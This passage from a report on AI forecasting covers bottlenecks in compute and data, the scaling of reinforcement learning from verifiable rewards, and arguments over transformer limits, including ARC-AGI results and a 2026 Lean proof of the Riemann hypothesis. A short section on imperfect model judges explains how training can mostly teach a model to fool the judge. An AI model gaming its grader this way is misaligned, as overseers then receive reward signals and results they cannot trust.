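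Neither count measures how many gigawatts the votes blocked. When a town refuses a data centre, the firm usually builds it elsewhere, but the refusal can add months to a project that already takes years. If states began to pass similar restrictions, firms would find it much harder to build in a nearby town instead.

The dates below are for the largest training runs, and assume that demand keeps growing at roughly its recent pace.

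| Input | When it might bind | What would relieve it | How sure we are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public human text | 2027 to 2029 | Bigger models, repeated passes, synthetic and private text | Fairly sure that new text will run short, unsure how much it will slow progress |
| Chips and the money to buy them | 2028 to 2031 | New factories, cheaper chips, better algorithms, higher revenue | Nearly certain that growth will slow, unsure of the year |
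| Electricity | Around 2030 | New power plants, efficient chips, runs spread over several sites | Unsure, since firms have several ways round it |
| Sites and building time | Already delaying some projects, more seriously from 2028 | Earlier orders, smaller sites, friendlier places | Very unsure, since much depends on whether local opposition becomes state or national law |

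## Whether reinforcement learning can carry progress if pretraining slows

A developer that runs short of new text can still train a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The usual reply to predictions of a stall is that developers move to another source of improvement when one slows down, and they have done so at least once. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone. OpenAI's published losses hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, which fits this account.

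Switching to reinforcement learning gets round a shortage of text but not a shortage of chips or electricity, because it needs plenty of both.

### From base model to reasoning model

RLVR starts with a problem that has a known answer. The model writes several attempts, say eight, which differ because software picks each token partly at random. A program checks each final answer and scores the attempt 1 or 0. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, attempt $i$ with score $r_i$ gets an "advantage" of

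$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The updated model then tries more problems.

Nobody grades the individual steps of the model's reasoning. Over thousands of rounds, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or starting again with another approach, become more common. Many of these habits take extra tokens, so the model also learns to reason for longer.

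If every attempt at a problem fails, each one's score equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Very hard problems are therefore almost useless for training. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.16% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries.

OpenAI didn't explain in detail how it trained o1. DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. In one experiment, called R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model without first showing it worked examples. Accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 100,000 GPU-hours, or only 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. It also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times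 as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1.

### More training or longer answers

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute. Both showed roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but the line for inference was steeper. Ord calculates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

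The effects of training compute and inference compute are hard to separate completely, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought. In one comparison of a base model with a reasoning model, Ord found that this training helped somewhat even when answer length was held fixed, but that the larger gain came from letting the model write about 30 times as much.

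They also cost a firm money in different ways. It pays for training once, but for longer answers every time somebody uses the model. By Ord's estimate, ten times more reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens. That was an excellent bargain while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget, but the bargain gets worse with each step:

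| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | After a tenfold increase | Rise in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 times |

xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the firm had already reached the third row. Ord expected the other leading firms to get there soon, and thought that one more tenfold increase would be the end of cheap gains.

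Expensive training can still be worth it for a popular model. Starting from the third row, a tenfold increase adds 4.5 times the original training cost, whereas tripling the length of every answer adds twice the original serving cost. More training is cheaper if the firm expects to spend more than 2.25 times the original training cost on serving the model. For the next tenfold increase, that threshold is about ten times higher.

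Ord's most pessimistic estimate is that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Each new GPT generation had used about 100 times more pretraining compute, which he equates to 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so six instead of three. For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits much of OpenAI's progress over the three generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. One reason for the gap is that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. In pretraining it gets a correction for every token, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards it may write 16,000 tokens and be graded only on whether the final answer was right.

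The figure of a million is a guess based on two rough ratios, and much of the evidence comes from one mathematics competition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of Ord's argument but objects that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. It also objects that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls fast, so a long chain of thought that is too expensive this year may be affordable next year.

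Capability has kept rising quickly since Ord wrote in October 2025, but this isn't a clean test of his forecast. He assumed that pretraining would stay stalled, and OpenAI's base models began to improve again in 2026. That improvement does count against his broader worry that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

### Where the curve flattens

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning scales. They trained mostly on mathematics problems, using a model with 8 billion parameters, and measured how often it solved 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted the results better than a power law:

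$$\frac{R - R_0}{A - R_0} = \frac{C^B}{C^B + C_{\text{mid}}^B}$$

Here $R$ is the success rate after training with compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, the formula closely predicted the next 50,000.

Their best recipe had a ceiling, $A$, of 61%, so the model would never have scored much above that on these problems, however long they trained it. But $A$ depends on the model, the problems and the recipe. In one experiment, the team raised it from 52% to 61% just by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer. A curve fitted before that fix would have made a rounding problem look like a limit of reinforcement learning. Longer chains of thought also raised the ceiling, though progress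 was slower at first. A larger model raised it too, and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

The exponent $B$ varies a lot too. Khatri's team measured about 2 for their recipe, which means a model goes from 20% to 80% of its possible gain with four times the compute. Ord's figure of 10,000 times implies an exponent of 0.3, if accuracy can range from 0 to 100%. OpenAI's gains therefore came much more slowly but continued over a much wider range of compute. Khatri's team trained repeatedly on the same problems, and a firm's gains may not level off so soon if it keeps adding new ones.

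Results from 2026 don't settle how far reinforcement learning can improve models. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to keep producing steady gains, on a logarithmic scale, over many thousands of steps. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a straight line on such a scale or an S-curve better predicts the gains. Both fitted the first 200 steps of training almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, a model trained on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, but one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Steady gains so far are therefore weak evidence that the gains will continue.

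### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, it will eventually run out of hidden ability to bring out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If its chance on a single attempt is $p$, its chance over $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Two invented problems show how training can help on one version of this measure and hurt on another:

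| | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average score, one attempt | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average score, 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue's team found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current RLVR can achieve.

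In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) think this conclusion goes too far. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, it would almost certainly solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can't raise the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's answers more alike, which lowers the score on other problems. In their experiment, training for 20 passes over the data instead of 5 raised the one-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut the 256-attempt score from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

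Other experiments found both gains and losses. Cheng and colleagues saw the 1,024-attempt score fall on most mathematics tests but rise from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a task the base model could rarely do. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess puzzles, where they could see the probability a small transformer gave each legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but also strengthened some wrong moves.

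Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about three times in 10,000. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will solve it 59% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes it couldn't solve the problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities in roughly this way, by improving simple skills until the model can chain them together.

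Studies of the networks' internals haven't settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, but *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs without changing how it represents arithmetic errors internally. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that the outcome depends on what the base model can already do. Training makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and is most likely to produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it.

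How much ability is left to bring out matters more for forecasting. Chen's model solved 37% of problems with one attempt and 75% with 256, so even if Yue's team are right, better training could roughly double its score before the base model became the limit. To improve beyond that, the model would have to start solving harder problems. Developers can help it do so with a curriculum that moves gradually from easier problems to harder ones, or with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. Yue's team found that distillation, unlike RLVR, gave models new ways of reasoning, but the firm with the strongest model can't use it because it has no stronger model to learn from.

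### Work that no program can check

A program can run code against tests or compare a number with the right answer, but it can't reliably judge a business plan or a research proposal. Developers can train a second model to do the judging, but its mistakes do the most damage on the hardest tasks. Suppose this judge approves every good answer and also 5% of the bad ones:

| Share of attempts that are good | Share of rewards that go to bad answers |
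|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% |

In the last row, most of the training teaches the model to fool the judge. Exact checks avoid this problem, which is a major reason developers have concentrated on mathematics and programming.

AI firms could also hope that training on checkable problems makes a model better at everything else, but the evidence is mixed. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. The speed-up that Epoch AI measured was also mostly in mathematics and programming.

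Developers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to work that is harder to score. In a 2026 interview, Yann Dubois, who works on post-training at OpenAI, described a move from verifiable rewards towards messier measures of usefulness (The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*). Khatri and colleagues suggest rewarding parts of a task and using judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. Such judges take more compute, though, and someone still has to check that they are right. The best models don't meet the standards Epoch AI sets for its own staff's work, which suggests that these methods need further development.

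### Progress on the same base model

Ivanov has made the most direct estimate of how fast models would improve if pretraining stood still. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. He adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. Among models with equal losses, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

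The release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months apart from base-model loss, including longer reasoning and better training data. It also includes distillation, which could make the estimate too high for the leading firms. But those firms may have better methods and far more compute for reinforcement learning, which would make it too low. Ivanov is especially unsure what would happen if base models stopped improving altogether. Firms would put more effort into post-training, but they would also use up the easy gains sooner.

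OpenAI's own record offers a rough check, because its loss barely moved for so long:

| Period | Base model's loss | ECI score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to April 2025 (GPT-4o to o3) | Flat | 128 to 147 | 21 |
| April to December 2025 | Roughly flat | 147 to 152 | 7 or 8 |
| December 2025 to September 2026 | Fell | 152 to 166 | 19 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the rate in the middle row could easily be off by half. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if reinforcement learning gives a large boost when a firm first adopts it and a smaller one afterwards. The middle rate is also close to Ivanov's 6.9. Progress then sped up again when OpenAI's base models improved, although its post-training was presumably improving too.

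Experiments also suggest that better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with between 5 million and a billion parameters, then gave a range of them different amounts of reinforcement learning. A lower pretraining loss reliably predicted a better score after reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The team found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. As total compute grew, the best results came from devoting a larger share of it to reinforcement learning. For the smallest model in this comparison, the best share rose from 5% to 32%, so most of the compute still went to pretraining.

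Post-training can only partly replace better base models. If pretraining stopped improving now, the best guess is that the leading models would keep improving at about half their recent pace for a year or two, mostly on tasks whose results software can check. Progress would probably then slow further unless developers found cheaper methods, because another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise the total training bill nearly tenfold.

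## Whether the transformer itself is the bottleneck

If post-training can only partly make up for stalled pretraining, developers may eventually need a different kind of model. Several prominent researchers think they already do. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ..." Sutskever thinks the field has returned to an "age of research", this time with big computers. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, doubts that LLMs can invent anything truly new. All three appear in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. Gary Marcus and Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, have made similar criticisms.

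Most of these arguments would apply equally to an LLM with no attention layers, though people often sum them up by saying that transformers have reached their limits.

| Argument | Who makes it | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs stop learning when training ends | Sutton, Sutskever | Frozen weights |
| They need far more examples than people do | Sutskever, LeCun | The whole training method, including next-token prediction |
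| Predicting text gives them no reliable model of the world | LeCun, Marcus, Sutton | Next-token prediction, and text as data |
| They do a limited amount of computation for each token | LeCun, complexity theorists | The transformer |
| They only recombine what they already know | Cao, Marcus | Frozen weights, and networks without explicit symbols |

### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better at the job over months, but an LLM doesn't, because its developer freezes its weights before release and every conversation starts from the same copy. Sutton thinks an intelligent agent keeps learning from the results of its actions for as long as it runs. Sutskever has likewise compared the system he wants to build to an eager fifteen-year-old who still has to learn each job.

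The argument only works if nothing outside the weights can substitute for lasting learning. Developers have tried giving models longer contexts, letting them save notes to files, and retraining them regularly. ARC-AGI-3 is a good small-scale test of the first two because it puts an agent into a puzzle game without explaining the rules or the goal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that run on an open-weight Qwen model and do no training on the test games. They try short batches of moves, then write down confirmed rules, rejected guesses, and scripts worth reusing. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

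Better memory management can greatly improve the performance of the same model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping GPT-5.6's earlier reasoning available and turning on compaction, which shortens old context to make room. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on. Some of what looked like an inability to learn therefore came from poor memory management.

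But a game is much shorter than a career. Suppose an agent reads and writes 50 tokens a second for eight hours a day. It would process 1.44 million tokens a day, filling a million-token context before the day ends. Over 250 working days it would process 360 million tokens, and more than 99.7% of them wouldn't fit in that context. People also forget most of what happens to them, but they keep their skills. Skills such as playing the violin are hard to write down in notes or learn by reading.

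Retraining can teach skills, but it usually produces one new model for everybody, months later. A company that wanted a model to master its own accounting system would need a private copy of the weights, and might have to repeat the training when the developer released a better model. Training on new material can also damage what a network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

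None of this is specific to transformers. Catastrophic forgetting affects neural networks in general, and researchers described it in the 1980s. Transformers can also learn during use if developers let them. In the 2024 contest on the original ARC puzzles, leading teams briefly trained their models on each puzzle's examples before answering it. This is far less than learning a profession, but the architecture did not prevent the weights from changing after release.

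### A hundred thousand times too much data

The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on little text, estimate that a child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, roughly 110,000 times as many. Sutskever considers this gap part of a more basic fault, that models generalise much worse than people do.

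Driving shows a similar gap. A contributor to Transformer logged 50 supervised hours before getting a licence in Florida, which is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, about 130,000 times as far, plus billions of miles in simulation. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its total includes the miles its cars drove after they were good enough to carry passengers. But Waymo's software isn't an LLM, so needing a lot of data is not just a result of predicting text.

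The apparent size of the gap depends on what counts as data. LeCun often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens, at four bytes each, come to $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. LeCun uses this calculation to argue that models should learn from video, but it also undermines the idea that children learn from very little. But sight can't explain everything, since children blind from birth still learn to talk.

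Evolution may account for some of the rest. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, suggests that people may be better at learning things that matter in the human world. Within minutes of birth, babies prefer looking at shapes arranged like a face. Nobody is born with a similar head start in predicting how proteins fold, so the human advantage could be much smaller there.

The gap is hard to attribute to the transformer. In the experiments with weight decay and ensembling, researchers cut the text they needed to about a fifth of the usual amount by changing how they trained their models, without changing the design. Variants of the transformer also won BabyLM in 2023 and 2024. But a fivefold saving is tiny compared with a factor of 100,000, and no rival architecture has come close to closing the gap either. The argument against the transformer is strongest for work with little data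 to learn from, such as a procedure that only one company uses. Where developers can generate millions of exercises, as in mathematics, they can tolerate a model that needs many examples.

### Othello and the streets of New York

An agent has to predict what its actions will do in order to plan. LeCun and Marcus argue that a text predictor doesn't need to learn how the world works, because it can do well by picking up regularities in how people write. Such a model would sound right in familiar situations and fail in unfamiliar ones. Sutton adds that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen.

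Kenneth Li and colleagues tested part of this in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. They gave it neither the rules nor any board positions, yet only about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to work out the position on the board from the first network's internal activity. It got about 98% of the squares right. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in that position. The model had therefore built a representation of the board and was using it to predict moves, rather than just repeating common sequences.

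Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always predicted legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it contained impossible streets, some of which crossed over others on nonexistent flyovers. These mistakes mattered when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, which cut one model's success rate from nearly 100% to 67%.

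The Othello and taxi results are compatible. Random Othello games include many positions that sensible players would avoid, so a model needs the actual rules to predict them. Efficient taxi routes are much less varied, so a model can predict them well even with an inaccurate map. Vafa's team found that models trained on randomly chosen routes formed more accurate maps and handled detours better. They also tested two Othello models, and the one trained on random games had a coherent picture of the game, while the one trained on tournament games did not. All of these models were transformers, so the difference came from their training data.

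This supports LeCun's warning that good prediction doesn't guarantee a good world model, but it isn't a reason to replace the transformer. LeCun's own alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. One version, V-JEPA 2, is still built from transformers, but it is trained on video instead of text, with a different objective. A robot using it followed commands to move objects it had not seen before.

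Training on video doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Google's Genie 3 generates interactive scenes that last a few minutes. World Labs, a company that makes a similar system, wrote that such worlds "may look flawless from above" but fall apart when someone tries to drive through them. The New York models had much the same fault.

### A fixed number of steps per token

The argument most directly about the transformer is that its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in a row before it outputs a token. This limit is the same for an easy sum as for a step in a hard proof. LeCun has made this criticism informally, and complexity theorists have formalized it.

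Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody swaps pairs of them $n$ times. The obvious way to find their final order takes $n$ steps, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a number of components that grows at most polynomially with that length. Complexity theorists generally believe that the cup problem is outside this class. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can answer it immediately for every $n$.

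Written-out reasoning removes this limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it only has to apply the next swap to the line it has just written. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps slightly generalised transformers. If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length itself, the model can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve, including tracking the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial in the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

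These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, which training may never find. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they are a poor guide to when a real model will fail. One method for tracking the cups combines the swaps in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in 10 rounds, and a billion in 30. If each round takes one or two layers, the 61 layers of the largest K2 model are enough for any sequence of swaps that would fit in its context.

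Changing the architecture might not help. Merrill, Sabharwal and Jackson Petty later showed that state-space models, a popular alternative to attention, have much the same limit. This is because developers want to train on all positions in a text at once, and a network that allows this can't also pass through thousands of dependent steps. Older recurrent networks can take that many steps in principle, but they train slowly.

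This objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to reasoning models, though they can be slow. At 50 tokens a second, a problem that needs a million written steps takes over five hours. For many such problems, the model can instead write a short program for an ordinary computer to run. Researchers are also experimenting with looped transformers, such as Ouro-Thinking in Raschka's gallery, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. These are still transformers, but they can take more steps without writing more text.

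### Recombination and the mathematics of 2026

Cao compares an LLM to a very dense net that developers can weave more tightly by adding data and parameters, but that will always have some holes. He argues that because an LLM's weights and architecture stay fixed after training, it can recombine what it has stored but can't form a new concept, as people did with number and entropy. Marcus has long argued that neural networks do well near their training examples and badly on inputs further from them. Both want to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

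New ideas are difficult to recognise. When an engineer asked the system from Cao's own company for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, it proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar design. Scientists have published papers on butterfly-wing structures for decades, so either system could have relied on that work.

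Mathematics offers better tests, because people can check whether a problem was open. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) lists some of the results from 2026. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of other solutions. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the prime numbers can deviate from their expected distribution.

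The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, which several independently written checkers had accepted. The result makes it harder to argue that AI had only solved famous problems that happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who points out that for decades people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign.

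So the claim that LLMs can only recombine is false if recombining means rearranging published proofs. The ingredients may still all have been old. The proof adapts Sergei Stepanov's method for a related problem. That method uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with an extremely long chain of theta lifts, an existing tool from another part of number theory.

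Zador tried to measure this kind of borrowing in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, using software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of its links between steps joined two fields, also the highest share. His sample includes only two proofs found with AI, and the sorting relied on file names and the names of results. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, warns readers about this. Still, his finding fits mathematicians' comments that AI proofs range more widely than human ones.

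Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said in March 2026 that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof, so a new connection looks much more likely. An earlier result fits the same pattern. In August, Claude (2026) wrote a paper about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The paper's listed topics include pair correlation, from the 1970s, and Sylvester's law of inertia, a theorem about matrices from the 1850s. Anthropic presented this result as extending mathematicians' ideas.

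If recombination includes all this, most human mathematics is recombination too. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by connecting elliptic curves with modular forms, and nobody thinks less of his proof because both already existed. Cao's objection counts against LLMs in particular only if it is the narrower claim that they can't create concepts that people then find useful.

The Riemann proof doesn't settle that yet. De Toffoli and Duede argue that something no person can follow isn't really a proof, because a proof should give people understanding. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don’t even know why the theorem is true". This is a good reason to be dissatisfied with the proof, but it isn't evidence that the proof contains no new ideas, since one could be somewhere in its 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized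 Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote it in a more manageable 76,000 or so lines within five days. If mathematicians extract a concept from it and use it on other problems, Cao's narrower claim will be much harder to defend.

Two features of the project do favour the critics. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude for weeks, although he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Claude also had Lean, the kind of symbolic system that Cao and Marcus want to add to LLMs. Lean can reject a false step but can't suggest a theta lift, so the ideas had to come from Claude or Alpöge. But the critics can fairly say that exact checking helped, and few other fields have anything like it.

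### The record on ARC-AGI

In 2019, François Chollet, then at Google, designed ARC, a test for abilities that he thought deep learning lacked. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers to old puzzles doesn't help much. ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles harder in 2025. ARC-AGI-3 replaced them with interactive games in March 2026, to test whether agents can "adapt on the fly", in the words of ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

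| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry, a program search without an LLM | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | About 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of o3 | 76% or 88%, depending on compute |
| Spring 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | About 3% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 24% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 63% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it |
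| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 91% |

The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is the most informative, because SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built both on the same base model. If so, the score rose from about 5% to at least 76% without a new architecture or even new pretraining. The preview of o3 had trained on some of the public ARC puzzles, which probably helped. But the earlier low score was mostly due to a lack of suitable training, rather than to a limit of transformers, as critics had thought.

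The contest results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Contest entries must run offline on modest hardware, so they usually trail the leading commercial models. Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-2 ran on four graphics processors for up to twelve hours. Several agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another checked and revised the results. He attributes the score of 87.22 to many complementary choices in design and training, none of them decisive on its own.

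Astra's two September scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much results depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard harness, which carries forward notes the model selects. With an adapter for the provider's own system, the same model got almost everything right, EconoTimes reported in October. Someone who saw only the lower score might have blamed the transformer for the missing 37 points.

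ARC-AGI-1 took five years to beat, ARC-AGI-2 about 21 months in the contest, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months with the adapter. The times have shortened partly because developers now work on these tests deliberately. The games are short and self-contained, so a perfect score doesn't mean that an agent can learn a messy job over several months. But now that all three versions have been beaten, they no longer support the claim that transformers can't handle unfamiliar puzzles.

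### An architecture that keeps changing

Developers are no longer scaling up the original 2017 transformer, though critics sometimes write as if they were. Ian Barber, who worked at Meta when it built its first Llama models, remembers them as a clean stack of repeated modules. In *LLMs are complicated now* (2026), he compares Llama 3 with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a recent open-weight model, and finds the newer design much more complicated.

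One change to the transformer is called mixture of experts. Developers replace the small ordinary network that follows attention in each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and add a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can then store more without needing proportionally more computation. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token.

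Developers have also changed attention itself, mainly to make long texts cheaper. With sparse attention, the model uses only some of the earlier tokens. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, first gives every earlier token a quick score and then applies full attention to the best 2,048. For the 100,000th token in a text, that is about a fiftieth of the usual number. Linear attention goes further and does away with the growing list of keys and values. In its simplest form, the layer keeps a table $S$ of fixed size and updates it at each token:

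$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{T}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Here $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the key, value and query for token $t$, and $o_t$ is the layer's output. The first equation adds the new token to the table, and the second looks something up in it. The work for each token stays the same however long the text is, but a small table fills up. If each key contains 128 numbers, the table can hold at most 128 associations before they start to interfere with one another, whereas ordinary attention stores every token separately.

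Linear attention processes text by updating a fixed-size memory one token at a time, so it is a kind of recurrent network, the family of designs that the transformer replaced. Developers can train these new versions in parallel, which the older ones didn't allow. Many models now combine linear attention with the transformer's full attention. Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear both use full attention in one layer out of four. In the other three, Qwen3.5 uses an improved form of linear attention that can erase outdated entries from its memory. The full-attention layers can still find an exact name or number from much earlier in the text.

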